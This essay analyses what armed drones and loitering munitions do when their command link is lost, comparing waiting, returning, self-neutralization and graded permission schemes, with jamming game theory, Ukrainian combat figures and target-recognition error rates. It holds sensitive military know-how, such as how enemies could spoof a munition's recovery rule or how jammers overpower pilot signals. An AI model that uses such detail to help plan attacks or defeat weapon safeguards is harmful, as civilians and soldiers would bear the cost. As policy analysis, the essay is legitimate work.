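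Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticize the Pentagon's 2023 directive on similar grounds. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining what is appropriate or who decides. Officials can waive its senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The 2023 version also dropped several references to "control". It defines an unintended engagement as force against an unintended target, whereas the 2012 version also counted unintended damage. A Pentagon official replied that "control" had caused confusion and that the new definition was meant to be broader. Human Rights Watch welcomes one change, which added a geographic limit to the earlier time limit.

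Human Rights Watch's disagreement with the directive applies to lost-link settings, although the review does not discuss them. Under the directive, safety does not mean never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch argues that never engaging may be right for a weapon that operates without meaningful human control or that targets people. Someone who accepts this argument would want at least the weapons that choose their own targets to stop when contact is lost.

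### Comparing the cautious options

"Stop" can mean waiting, returning or self-neutralizing, and these differ in what they cost and whom they endanger.

Waiting is the only one of the three options that can still end in a strike a person has approved on current information. How often it does depends on how long interruptions last. If they average five minutes and their lengths are exponentially distributed, a munition that can circle for 20 minutes will regain contact 98 percent of the time. If they average an hour, it will do so only 28 percent of the time. An enemy can keep jamming indefinitely, so a munition circling inside the jammed area may never regain contact. It's better to fall back to where the link last worked and wait there, much as Corbett's reconnaissance drone flies back until it can report.

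The munition is exposed to enemy fire while it waits, and friendly troops may not want to move beneath it. Scharre notes that a malfunctioning weapon that no longer responds to commands could hamper an army much as an accidental minefield would. When the link comes back, the operator needs to look at the target again, because a munition that resumes its dive without this check acts on old information and loses the benefit of having waited.

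Returning saves an expensive aircraft and takes the warhead away from civilians near the target. But it may lead the enemy to the crew, and it sends an armed aircraft toward friendly air defenses with no one able to explain what it is doing. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had misclassified as a missile. Armies can reserve routes and altitudes for returning drones, but a drone with spoofed navigation may stray from them. After the drone lands, someone has to approach it and make the warhead safe.

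Self-neutralization needs no navigation, but it is irreversible, so a munition that disarms after a half-second gap in the signal is wasted. The mechanism can also fail. If 1,000 munitions try to disarm and 2 percent of the mechanisms don't work, 20 live warheads end up on the ground, which is why a backup is desirable, such as a fuze that can't fire once its battery is flat. If a munition disarms but stays intact, the enemy can study its electronics. Blowing it up instead scatters fragments over whatever is below.

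For a one-way munition that can still determine its position, the most sensible cautious plan is probably to fly back toward its last point of contact, circle there for a fixed time, and then disarm over ground that the crew picked before launch. If it has also lost its position, it should disarm at once, unless it is over a town or friendly troops, which the crew would have to judge from the planned route.

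### Whether caution only moves the harm to one's own side

Critics object that stopping might spare bystanders, but it would leave a platoon pinned down by a machine gun without help, and soldiers would certainly be harmed.

A disconnected weapon may also hit soldiers, who are often closer to the target than any civilian. If the platoon storms the gun position while the munition is out of contact, the munition will dive on its own side and nobody will be able to call it off. A reliable stop also helps the platoon plan. If they know the munition will disarm 15 minutes after losing contact, they know when they can advance. If it keeps searching for a target instead, they have to wait until it attacks or they are sure it has run out of fuel.

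The earlier calculation of lives saved and lost can also account for aging information, using the same rate of 5 percent an hour and assuming that every missed reason to cancel means hitting the wrong target. In the supply truck example, completing the mission was worthwhile only if the munition had at least about a 97 percent chance of being right. A munition that starts at 99 percent falls below that after about 20 minutes without contact. In the example of the soldiers under fire, the threshold was about two in three. A munition that starts at only 75 percent stays above that for about 2.4 hours, far longer than it would need to reach the gun.

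So the objection holds for urgent strikes in support of troops, at least when the munition is reasonably accurate and no other weapon is at hand. Scharre concedes this in a footnote, writing that a "fail deadly" rule may sometimes carry less risk overall for friendly forces. But the objection does not hold for the supply truck, where the army loses little by stopping. An army that completes every strike to help the pinned-down platoon will also complete strikes that no soldiers are waiting for.

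## The case for defaults that depend on the situation

When a weapon loses its communications link, a graded default removes some of the weapon's permissions and keeps others, according to conditions that people set before launch. This allows different responses for a mission to help a pinned-down platoon and a mission to hit a supply truck. A munition that always stops would leave the platoon without help, while one that always continues would take the same risks to hit the truck as to help the platoon. Scharre's "fail-safe" rule is a simple graded default whose only condition is a person's prior authorization. Supporters of graded defaults would add more conditions, mainly because a person's approval becomes less reliable as the situation changes.

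### What a default can depend on

Mission phase and type of target are the easiest conditions to write down. A munition can complete a dive at a target its operator has marked but give up a search if nobody has picked a target. US policy makes the same distinction. Permission to attack can last longer for a fixed target than for a mobile one. A truck moving at 50 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 400 meters after 30 seconds and within about 4 kilometers after five minutes, an area of more than 50 square kilometers. Permission to attack the truck should therefore expire quickly unless the camera has kept it in view. It also matters whether the target is a person or an object, since only a person can surrender. A default could withdraw permission to attack people as soon as the link drops and still allow an attack on a radar.

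Limits on time and area are both needed. A munition flying at 100 kilometers an hour with only a 20-minute time limit can end up 33 kilometers away, and one with only an area limit can circle over a village for three hours while people come and go. Scharre (2023) points out that the Pentagon's 2023 directive allows other environmental and operational constraints besides its limits on time and area, so most of the conditions described here would fit into existing US policy.

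The time limit on an approval should start at the last human decision about the target, not at the loss of the link. Otherwise each brief reconnection would reset the limit, and an approval could stay valid indefinitely on a munition with a patchy signal.

An area limit also depends on accurate navigation. Suppose the approved area is a circle two kilometers across, and the munition's position estimate drifts by 100 meters a minute once satellite navigation fails. After more than ten minutes, the error may exceed a kilometer, so the munition could be outside the circle even if its estimate puts it at the center.

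The presence of civilians is the hardest condition to check. A crew can load the locations of schools and hospitals before launch, and a camera may detect a bus beside the target. This evidence should only ever remove permission to fire, because a street that looks empty may have people indoors or under the trees.

Each extra condition also stops some attacks that should have gone ahead. If a rule has seven conditions and each check independently fails in error 3 percent of the time, the munition will hold fire on about 19 percent of those attacks. Designers therefore have a reason to leave out checks that a particular target doesn't need.

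### Oktenli's permission scheme

In August 2026, Burak Oktenli described a scheme of this kind in his article for the Modern War Institute. He separates legal authority, which belongs to commanders and operators, from a weapon's "permission state", the set of actions its software may carry out without fresh human input. His scheme has four parts:

1. Designers list the evidence that each action requires. Navigation might need only working motion sensors. A strike might need a reliable position, a recent match between the camera image and the target, a location inside the approved area, and no protected site nearby. Lawyers and commanders see this list before the weapon enters service.
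2. Permissions contract at once and return slowly. If a required piece of evidence fails, the weapon immediately loses the actions that depend on it. It regains them only after good evidence has persisted, an independent source has corroborated it, an operator has given new input, or some combination of these.
3. A restored permission applies only to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, the position estimate or the software version changes before the strike, the permission lapses.
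4. Testers attack the recovery rule. They jam and spoof the weapon while plotting its permissions over time, and look for cases where permission to fire returns too early or flips on and off.

Oktenli would let the numbers vary by weapon. A short-range defensive system facing a mass attack would need a different recovery rule from a loitering munition near civilians, probably a faster one. But he wants every weapon to have a "degraded-mode floor", meaning useful things it can still do after losing permission to engage, such as tracking a target, relaying data or returning to a set area. The reconnaissance drone that Corbett describes would need little more than this floor.

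### Why a brief clean signal should not restore permission to fire

A thermostat with a single threshold of 20 degrees would keep switching the heating on and off as the room hovered around that temperature. A real thermostat might instead switch it on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Between the two thresholds, whether the heating is on depends on which one the room reached last, an effect engineers call hysteresis.

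Oktenli applies the idea to a small ground robot in his *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*. Software gives the robot's sensors a trust score, reduces the robot's permissions if the score falls below 0.6, and restores them only if it rises above 0.8. If the scores were 0.85, 0.58, 0.63, 0.59 and 0.65, a single threshold of 0.6 would change the permissions four times, while the two thresholds would change them only once, when the score fell to 0.58.

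The robot must also wait a minimum time before raising its permission level, and the level can change at most twice in any ten seconds. A weapon would need an exception to this cap for reductions. Otherwise, an enemy could provoke two quick changes and leave the weapon unable to reduce its permissions for the rest of the ten seconds.

Outside warfare, quick recovery can make sense. The control software in *JW-ASTClaw* (2026), written for a remote solar telescope, stops using its online language model only after three failed calls in a row, and one successful call restores full operation. No adversary is trying to deceive the telescope, and separate safety checks review every command. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots that work around people, is closer to Oktenli's rule. It recommends that a robot resume only after the problem is resolved and its authority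 is renewed.

A hypothetical example shows how much waiting helps. Suppose that under jamming, each one-second check of a signal has a 10 percent chance of looking clean. If one clean check restores permission to fire, the munition has a 99.8 percent chance of regaining it within a minute. If it needs five clean checks in a row, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000.

This calculation treats the checks as independent, but a steady false signal from an enemy can pass any number of them in a row. Waiting therefore helps against noise and short pulses but not against sustained spoofing. To guard against spoofing, the munition needs confirmation from a source the enemy's transmitter doesn't affect, such as a camera that matches the ground to stored images, or a new decision from its crew.

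### One munition, one radar

Suppose a crew approves a strike on an air-defense radar at known coordinates. They allow the munition to complete the strike without contact for up to ten minutes after the approval, within a kilometer of the radar, provided its position is reliable and its camera recognizes the target. If the munition loses permission to engage, it can regain that permission before the ten minutes are up if satellite navigation works for 30 seconds and agrees with the camera's position estimate, or if the crew looks at a current image and approves the strike again.

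| Time | Event | Navigate | Observe | Track | Engage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Crew approves the strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2:00 | Link fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 10:00 and only near the radar |
| 4:00 | Satellite navigation fails | Yes, using motion sensors | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7:00 | Link returns for three seconds | Yes, using motion sensors | Yes, and sends an image | Yes | No |
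| 7:03 | Link fails again | Yes, using motion sensors | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10:00 | Approval expires | Only to the disarming area | Yes | No | No |

Losing the link at 2:00 doesn't end permission to engage, because the crew chose this particular radar and the munition can still find it. Permission ends when the munition loses satellite navigation. If its position estimate drifts by 100 meters a minute, the estimate may be 300 meters off by 7:00, and a civilian weather radar might stand 250 meters from the military one. The camera still works, so the munition can watch and follow whatever it finds, but it can no longer confirm that this is the radar the crew approved.

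The three seconds of contact at 7:00 are long enough to send an image but too short for anyone to study it and reply. If the software treated a restored link as a full recovery, the munition would regain its original approval while its position estimate was still unreliable and before anyone had looked at the target. But an authenticated order to abort should take effect at once, even if it arrives in those three seconds.

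If the link had lasted a minute, the crew could have compared the image with their own photographs and approved the strike again. The munition could then have attacked the object in that image. But the approval would have lapsed if smoke had hidden the object and the camera had then picked up a similar one.

### Simulations and combat experience

There is little experimental evidence for Oktenli's scheme. He says the rover's design is complete but its hardware is still being bought and built. The planned experiments include cutting the radio link. Oktenli (2026) also presents a drone version, with data from 250 simulated runs. Even if none of those runs had failed, they could not rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, in a simulator that resembles a battlefield.

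His technical report *HMAA* (2026) simplifies the scheme by combining operator quality, confidence in the context, environmental threat and sensor trust into a single authority score between 0 and 1, which places the system in one of five tiers. Because the formula multiplies its parts, very low sensor trust pulls the whole score down however good the rest may be. That is a sensible precaution for firing, but a single score can't easily represent a munition that has lost its position fix and still has a perfect view of the target. In that situation, the magazine article's approach would remove only the permissions that depend on position.

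Armed forces already divide functions between people and software in combat. In Operation Spiderweb, operators assigned the tasks and launched more than a hundred drones, while software helped the drones navigate, avoid one another and time the attack, according to *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025). Ukraine's target lock is a simple graded default because it preserves permission to hit one marked target and nothing else. These cases support letting software keep some functions when people lose control. They are much weaker evidence for letting a weapon give up permission to fire and later regain it by itself.

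### More states to test

Seven yes-or-no conditions have 128 possible combinations. Because of hysteresis, the same readings can also lead to different permissions depending on what happened earlier, so testers have to check the order in which things fail and recover. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that on the battlefield, weather, terrain, clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces could together produce billions to trillions of combinations.

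Supporters can reply that the program that grants permissions can be simple. The guidebook recommends runtime assurance, in which a predictable layer of software around the autonomous system monitors it and can force it into a safe state. Testers could check all 128 combinations in such a program. Oktenli argued in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute that the permission check should sit outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware, because an enemy who can manipulate the model's inputs can also manipulate what the model treats as permitted.

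This answers the objection for the permission rules but not for the evidence they rely on. If the recognition software labels a weather radar as a military one with high confidence, the rules will still allow the attack, however well they have been tested. The guidebook also warns that the boundary of safe behavior is hard to define and to check in real time, and that the extra layer needs its own verification. A graded default therefore requires much more testing than one that always stops. The difference is smaller when the alternative is a weapon that always completes its mission, because that weapon's recognition software needs testing too.

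An army can certify a system task by task, as the guidebook describes. A munition could enter service with permission to navigate and observe while disconnected, and gain permission to engage targets while disconnected only after further trials.

### Enemies who learn the rules and crews who can't predict them

Keeping the required signal time secret is a poor defense, because an enemy who recovers a few unexploded munitions may work out that permission returns after 30 seconds of good signal, and then supply 31 seconds of false signal. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

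A better rule requires evidence that is hard to fake even for someone who knows the rule. A cryptographically signed approval from the crew meets this standard as long as the keys stay secret, and two sensors that work in different ways come closer to it than one. Making the weapon hold fire is still possible, which gives the enemy a reason to jam, but tricking the weapon into attacking the wrong place becomes much harder.

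A graded default is harder to predict than a fixed one. A crew knows what a munition will do if it always disarms, but a graded default may depend on a smoke cloud that only the munition's camera can detect. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for. Oktenli's June article would limit the outcomes to four: act, hand the decision to a human, hold, or abort. Without a link, the munition can't hand over the decision, but a platoon waiting to cross a field still needs to know which of the other three will happen.

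With a fixed outer limit, such as disarming ten minutes after the last approval regardless of sensor readings, the platoon at least knows when it can advance. For the same reason, designers should prefer conditions the crew can check themselves, such as elapsed time and the approved area, over a trust score that exists only inside the weapon.

### Pressure to loosen the limits

Commanders will see the sorties that a strict threshold wastes but not the wrong strikes it prevents. After a week of wasted sorties, someone may raise the threshold from 30 seconds to 90, which makes the area where a moving truck could be nine times as large. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, describes the Pentagon as moving aggressively to field AI, which makes such changes more likely.

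Scharre observes that the 2023 revision of the US directive softened the requirement for testing and training, which must now "provide sufficient confidence" in proper performance rather than "ensure" it. But the same revision added the limit on area.

Tamper-resistant hardware can stop an enemy from changing the limits, but not an army that decides to change them itself. An all-or-nothing default can be loosened too, though switching a weapon from "disarm" to "continue" is harder to overlook than changing a limit from 30 to 90. Oktenli proposes writing the conditions down before fielding, where lawyers and testers can examine them. The US directive already requires a legal review when the Pentagon intends to modify a weapon, but changing one number in a settings file may not count as a modification.

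## How enemy jamming changes the calculation

Unlike a hill that blocks a drone's radio signal, soldiers with a jammer can choose when to cut the link, and once they know how a disconnected drone behaves, they can plan around it. If it circles for 20 minutes, they can jam for longer than that, and if it flies straight home, they can follow it to the crew. An army choosing a default behavior therefore can't treat the rate of lost links as fixed, because its choice affects how often the enemy jams.

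Jamming also tends to break the link near the most valuable targets. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that jammers became standard around command bunkers and artillery positions, and also appeared on tanks, rocket launchers and air-defense systems. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, portable Russian jammers cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 meters, while larger equipment with its own generators disrupts much wider areas. Even a small jammer is hard to overpower at close range. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so if a pilot 10 kilometers from the drone and a jammer 100 meters from it transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal arrives 10,000 times as strong.

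Jamming has drawbacks for the side that does it, though. The equipment costs money, a strong transmitter is easy to locate, and the noise disrupts that side's own drones too. CSIS cites Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time, as saying that Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. An enemy has reason to jam only if the damage it avoids outweighs these drawbacks, and that damage depends partly on what the attacker's drones do by default when they lose communications.

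### How many drones jamming brings down

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports how sorties ended for a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, small one-way quadcopters that a pilot steers through video goggles. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on the team in 2024 and 2025. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of sorties. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning brought it down in about 3 percent more, and interference from other drones ruined at least another 3 percent. In 43 percent of sorties, the drone hit its target and the warhead went off.

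This record comes from one team flying cheap analog drones in a sector with some of the heaviest fighting on the front. The 31 percent figure could also be too high or too low. It leaves out missions the team refused because it expected interference, but it includes flights that commanders insisted on when enemy jammers were almost certainly operating.

Forces that do the jamming claim much more. Maksym Skoretskyi, head of the electronic warfare department of Ukraine's Ground Forces, says in *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems* that jamming neutralizes over half of Russia's aerial targets. He doesn't explain how he got this figure, which includes weapons that missed because they lost satellite navigation as well as those that lost their command link. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), a post congratulating the corps'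 jamming specialists on their annual holiday, claims "up to" 95 percent. The 413th Regiment reports suppressing 696 Russian drones in 19 days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many drones got through.

A jamming crew also can't easily tell why a drone fell. Jajcay notes that batteries often die mid-flight, and a jammer operator who sees such a drone drop will probably count it as a success for the jammer. A loss rate of between a third and a half is only a guess, but it seems a fair one for ordinary radio-controlled drones in heavily jammed sectors.

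### How much onboard guidance helps

Onboard final guidance, such as the target lock that Ukrainian crews use, lets a drone continue its attack when jamming cuts the link close to the target. The New York Times describes an attack on warehouses near the occupied village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary piloted drones. A third drone, a Bumblebee made by a venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, lost contact during its dive but still hit the building. It was unclear whether the strike hurt anyone inside.

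CSIS estimates that this kind of guidance raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. That estimate rests on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who want to sell the equipment. It also requires the drone to land only within a "reasonable radius," not at a particular point on a tank. The Bumblebee's maker claims direct hits more than 70 percent of the time, but DroneXL (2026) traces that figure to a sales pamphlet. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official predicted hit rates of around 80 percent for AI-guided drones, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

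Jajcay's count offers a rough check on these claims. If every drone his team lost to enemy jamming had hit its target, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to 74 percent, and if half had, to about 59 percent. To reach 70 or 80 percent, the guidance must also correct a lot of pilot error, or the reported rates must exclude drones that failed before they locked on. The guidance could plausibly correct some pilot error, because CSIS reports success rates of only 10 to 15 percent for most cheap FPV missions, compared with 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots.

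People who use AI-enhanced weapons disagree about how good they are. Technicians told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. A pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that copes badly with vehicles on uneven ground. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), however, a Ukrainian pilot said he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometers away without AI.

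The technology has spread since these accounts. The journalist David Axe argues that it has "largely solved" the problem Jajcay described. His article *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) dates its large-scale use to 2025 on FPVs and 2026 on mid-range drones. The Singapore research school RSIS (2026) cites 130 assessed strikes by mid-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. This count shows that the drones work often enough to matter, but it leaves out the drones that missed, so it can't give a hit rate.

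A hit also does not always do much damage. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports data from Ukrainian special operators showing that disabling or destroying a heavily modified Russian armored vehicle takes 10 to 15 FPVs on average.

### A simple model of the choice

The numbers in this model are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Count a hit as worth 1 and the weapon itself as worth 0.05. The weapon has a 0.6 chance of hitting its target with a working link and a 0.5 chance if it continues without one. Continuing also carries a 0.01 chance of a grave error, such as a strike on a school bus or on friendly troops, which costs D. Once the link has failed, the army can expect:

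| Default | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Self-neutralize | −0.05 |
| Return safely | 0 |
| Continue | 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.01 × D |

Let D be the number of good hits an army would give up to avoid one grave error. Continuing is better than self-neutralizing if D is below 50, and better than a safe return if D is below 45. An army with a D of 30 should therefore let the weapon continue, while one with a D of 100 should stop it.

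The result depends heavily on the error rate. If the chance of a grave error were 0.001, the two thresholds would be 500 and 450. The weapon's price matters little here because it is low. For a munition worth 0.4 that could fly home, returning safely would be better once D exceeded 10.

### What happens when the enemy can choose

So far the link has failed on its own. Now suppose the enemy chooses whether to jam, that jamming lowers its payoff by 0.3 per sortie, and that each hit lowers its payoff by as much as it raises the attacker's. If the weapon stops when it loses the link, jamming cuts the chance of a hit from 0.6 to zero, which raises the enemy's payoff by 0.6 before the 0.3 is subtracted. If the weapon continues, the chance falls only to 0.5, and the gain is 0.1. Only the first gain exceeds 0.3, so the enemy benefits from jamming only if the weapon stops.

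Letting weapons strike without supervision when they lose contact could leave more of them under human control. If an army's weapons stop when they lose contact, the enemy jams, and all of them lose contact. If they carry on, the enemy leaves its jammers off, so the links keep working and operators can still call off attacks.

The table applies this to 1,000 sorties. It assumes 50 links would fail by accident even without jamming, and counts only errors by disconnected weapons.

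| Default | What the enemy does | Sorties with a working link | Expected hits | Expected grave errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Jams | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | Does not jam | 950 | 595 | 0.5 |
| Continue | Jams anyway | 0 | 500 | 10 |

In the second row, the completion default deters jamming. The army accepts a risk of unsupervised strikes, but few happen because the enemy has no reason to jam. This works only if the enemy knows how the weapons behave and the weapons hit more than 30 percent of the time without a link. Otherwise, jamming would save the enemy more than the 0.3 it gives up to jam.

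That second condition can fail even for weapons that need no link. GMLRS rockets, which the United States supplied to Ukraine, steer by satellite and inertial navigation, without an operator. Even so, their rate of successful hits fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 percent in 2025, according to Ukrainian data given to RUSI, a London think tank, and reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Jamming doesn't explain all of the decline, because Russian interceptors and inaccurate target coordinates also contributed. But a weapon that continues its mission after losing its command link can still miss if it can't determine its position.

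### Why the enemy often jams anyway

The third row of the table is closer to the situation in Ukraine. The deterrent works only if the enemy must pay for jamming on each sortie, but an army usually buys a jammer once and mounts it on a vehicle to protect the people inside. Switching it on then costs very little. If it costs 0.02, jamming is worthwhile against both kinds of weapon. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* describes short-range jammers as ubiquitous on Russian vehicles and fighting positions.

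Soldiers under attack jam approaching drones without knowing whether the drones will stop or continue their mission when jammed. Jajcay writes that Ukrainian infantry who heard a drone would switch on their portable jammers without checking whether the drone was one of their own.

The enemy also faces a mixture of drones. If a share s continue after losing contact and the rest stop or crash, jamming saves the enemy an average of 0.6 − 0.5 × s per sortie. Even at the original cost of 0.3, jamming remains worthwhile until 60 percent of the drones continue. The New York Times reported in late 2025 that drones under full human control still far outnumbered semi-autonomous ones. So if a single brigade changed the setting on its own drones, the enemy would probably keep jamming.

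An enemy may even gain from the attacker's mistakes, for instance if a disconnected drone dives on the troops who launched it. If each grave error were worth more than 20 hits to the enemy, jamming with a penalty of 0.3 would be worthwhile even against weapons that continue the mission.

When the enemy jams regardless, the completion default produces ten grave errors per thousand sorties and no extra human control. The army's choice then depends again on whether D is above or below about 50. The deterrent argument is more plausible where jamming has serious drawbacks for the enemy, for example where it takes a large transmitter that the attacker can find and destroy, or where it would also jam the enemy's own drones over a wide area.

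### Does a cautious default give the jammer a sanctuary?

One objection to a cautious default is that it protects anyone with a jammer from attack. In the model, an enemy who jams gives up 0.3 to avoid losing 0.6, and can repeat this against every sortie for as long as the jammer runs.

Oktenli replies in his Modern War Institute article that a weapon that can no longer engage should be given other useful work, and should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. In the model, if a drone that holds fire still does work worth 0.2, perhaps by bringing back coordinates for the artillery, jamming saves the enemy 0.4 instead of 0.6, so the jammer is still worth its cost. It would stop being worth it only if the drone's other work were worth more than 0.3, half the value of sending it to strike with a working link. Some reconnaissance may be worth that much, but the work of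 a cheap FPV that can only circle and watch probably isn't.

Withdrawing only some permissions does more to shrink the area a jammer protects, because the weapon can still finish an attack on a target that a person has already marked. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, told The New York Times that its guidance module could take control of a drone 400 meters from the target in early versions and 2,000 meters away by summer 2025. A portable jammer with a radius of 300 meters then reaches the drone long after the pilot has chosen the target. At 100 kilometers an hour, the drone flies the last 300 meters in about 11 seconds.

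A small jammer therefore gives little protection if drones complete attacks on marked targets by default, as long as their guidance works. The same 60 percent threshold applies, so a jammer costing 0.3 per sortie is no longer worth using if more than 60 percent of drones have a marked target before they lose contact. The army can deter jamming this way without letting its drones pick new targets.

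Jamming over a wide area is a harder problem because the link fails before the pilot has seen anything to mark. The army must then leave that area alone, let software choose the target, or use another weapon if it has one. Jajcay says he can't remember his team ever striking something beyond the range of mortars, which need no radio link. The jammer transmits, so the attacker may also be able to locate it and make it the preselected target. The objection that jamming creates a sanctuary is much stronger far behind the front, where mortars and most artillery can't reach.

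### Ways to keep the link

A fiber-optic cable defeats radio jamming and also lets a drone land beside a road and wait for hours with its operator still connected. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's decision to use fiber at scale proved far more effective than AI-based targeting.

But the cable can snag, and Jajcay warns that a drone that circles or doubles back may tangle it. This rules out two of the cautious defaults, loitering and return. A drone whose cable snaps also still needs a lost-link setting. Cable has become expensive too. According to The Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50-kilometer spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350. Both sides import most of their cable from China. A secure link also doesn't guarantee a hit. Army Technology passes on a report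 that fiber-optic drones fail to hit their targets as much as 80 percent of the time, though it is unclear where that figure comes from.

Radios can also resist jamming by frequency hopping, which means changing channel many times a second in a pattern shared only by the two ends. A jammer that can't follow the pattern has to spread its power over all the channels, so with 100 channels, the jamming on each is 100 times weaker. In the earlier example, however, the signal from the jammer beside the target was 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's, so it would still be 100 times as strong. Better radios therefore help less during the final approach than earlier on the way to the target.

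Anti-jamming measures can still make a large difference. The US manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming in 2022, and that it designed the later X10D to resist jamming. Jajcay found that frequency hopping was still rare on first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025.

Relay drones shorten the distance the signal travels and can carry it around hills. Russia's mesh networks work this way, and the Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia was also looking for other substitutes for Starlink after SpaceX blocked Russian users on February 1, 2026. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reports that the relays are expensive and the video often arrives late. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 56 meters during a two-second lag, so its operator may not see a bus pull up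 beside the target in time.

Satellite links avoid many of these problems. Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* describes Starlink as impossible for Russia to jam in the war's early months. But the company that supplies a link can cut it. In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of the service, lost their connections when they flew above a certain speed. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* says units reported failures at speeds as low as 90 kilometers an hour. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, and US officials each say they did not make the decision.

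Mint reports that drones worth millions of dollars drifted until they crashed. They evidently had no useful fallback for a lost link, though crews had good reason to think this link was hard to jam. A speed cap of about 160 kilometers an hour returned in November over Russian-occupied areas. The Institute for the Study of War, cited in UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel the Russian*, says the disruptions led Ukraine to lose more drones and cancel some missions.

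The effect was much smaller where Ukraine had other weapons it could use. UNN's *Starshield outages reduced the Ukrainian Armed Forces' interception of Russian drones* reports the institute's estimate that the interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 percent during the October disruption.

### Navigation without satellites or a pilot

Camera navigation, which relies on landmarks such as crossroads, helps when jamming also blocks satellite signals. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, a drone with camera navigation can fly home or continue through the jammed area until satellite navigation returns. The technology therefore makes both cautious and aggressive defaults more practical.

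Camera navigation doesn't restore the operator's view or the ability to call off a strike. It also depends on recognizable features on the ground. Skydio's system at first worked only below 30 meters because too few features were usable from higher up, though the company later extended it to 300 meters. Errors matter more on long flights. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a system error during a 200-kilometer flight without an operator's control could turn a drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

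A drone may not need to know its position to get through a short gap in the signal. CSIS describes a "cruise control" mode on the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. The pilot switches it on when they see the signal deteriorating, and the drone holds its altitude, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. At 100 kilometers an hour, it would cross a zone 600 meters wide in about 22 seconds, and the pilot could then take over again and look for a target. This works if the jammer is between the crew and the target, but not if it is mounted on the target.

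## How reliably a disconnected weapon finds the right target

Better guidance makes a drone more likely to hit what it aims at, but the drone can still aim at the wrong thing, such as an ambulance that its software has labeled an army truck. The hit rates that makers advertise don't measure how often this happens.

The risk of hitting the wrong target depends on who picks it. With the mass-produced Molniya, a human operator does. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, the Molniya's software then follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without classifying it. The software could presumably switch from one vehicle to another if the two passed close together, but otherwise any mistake about the target is the operator's.

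A drone that picks its own target also has to classify what its camera sees. It usually does this with an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around parts of the picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The drone attacks if the label is on its target list and the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it find more real targets but also attack more wrong ones. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted by UNN, says such software compares camera images with preloaded examples and doesn't understand the situation as an operator does.

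### Trucks, decoys, snow

Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* calls recognizing armored vehicles and howitzers "very achievable" because they look so different from anything else a drone is likely to see. But both armies also use civilian vehicles for much of their transport to and from the front, and a drone would struggle to identify one as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in.

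How often such a drone attacks the wrong target also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose its software recognizes 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian trucks for military ones, and the drone attacks the first match it finds. On a track near the front with 50 military trucks for every civilian one, about 1 attack in 5,000 would hit a civilian truck. On a road farther back with 50 civilian trucks for every military one, about 34 percent would. The share of attacks that hit the wrong target in one place therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, even with the same software.

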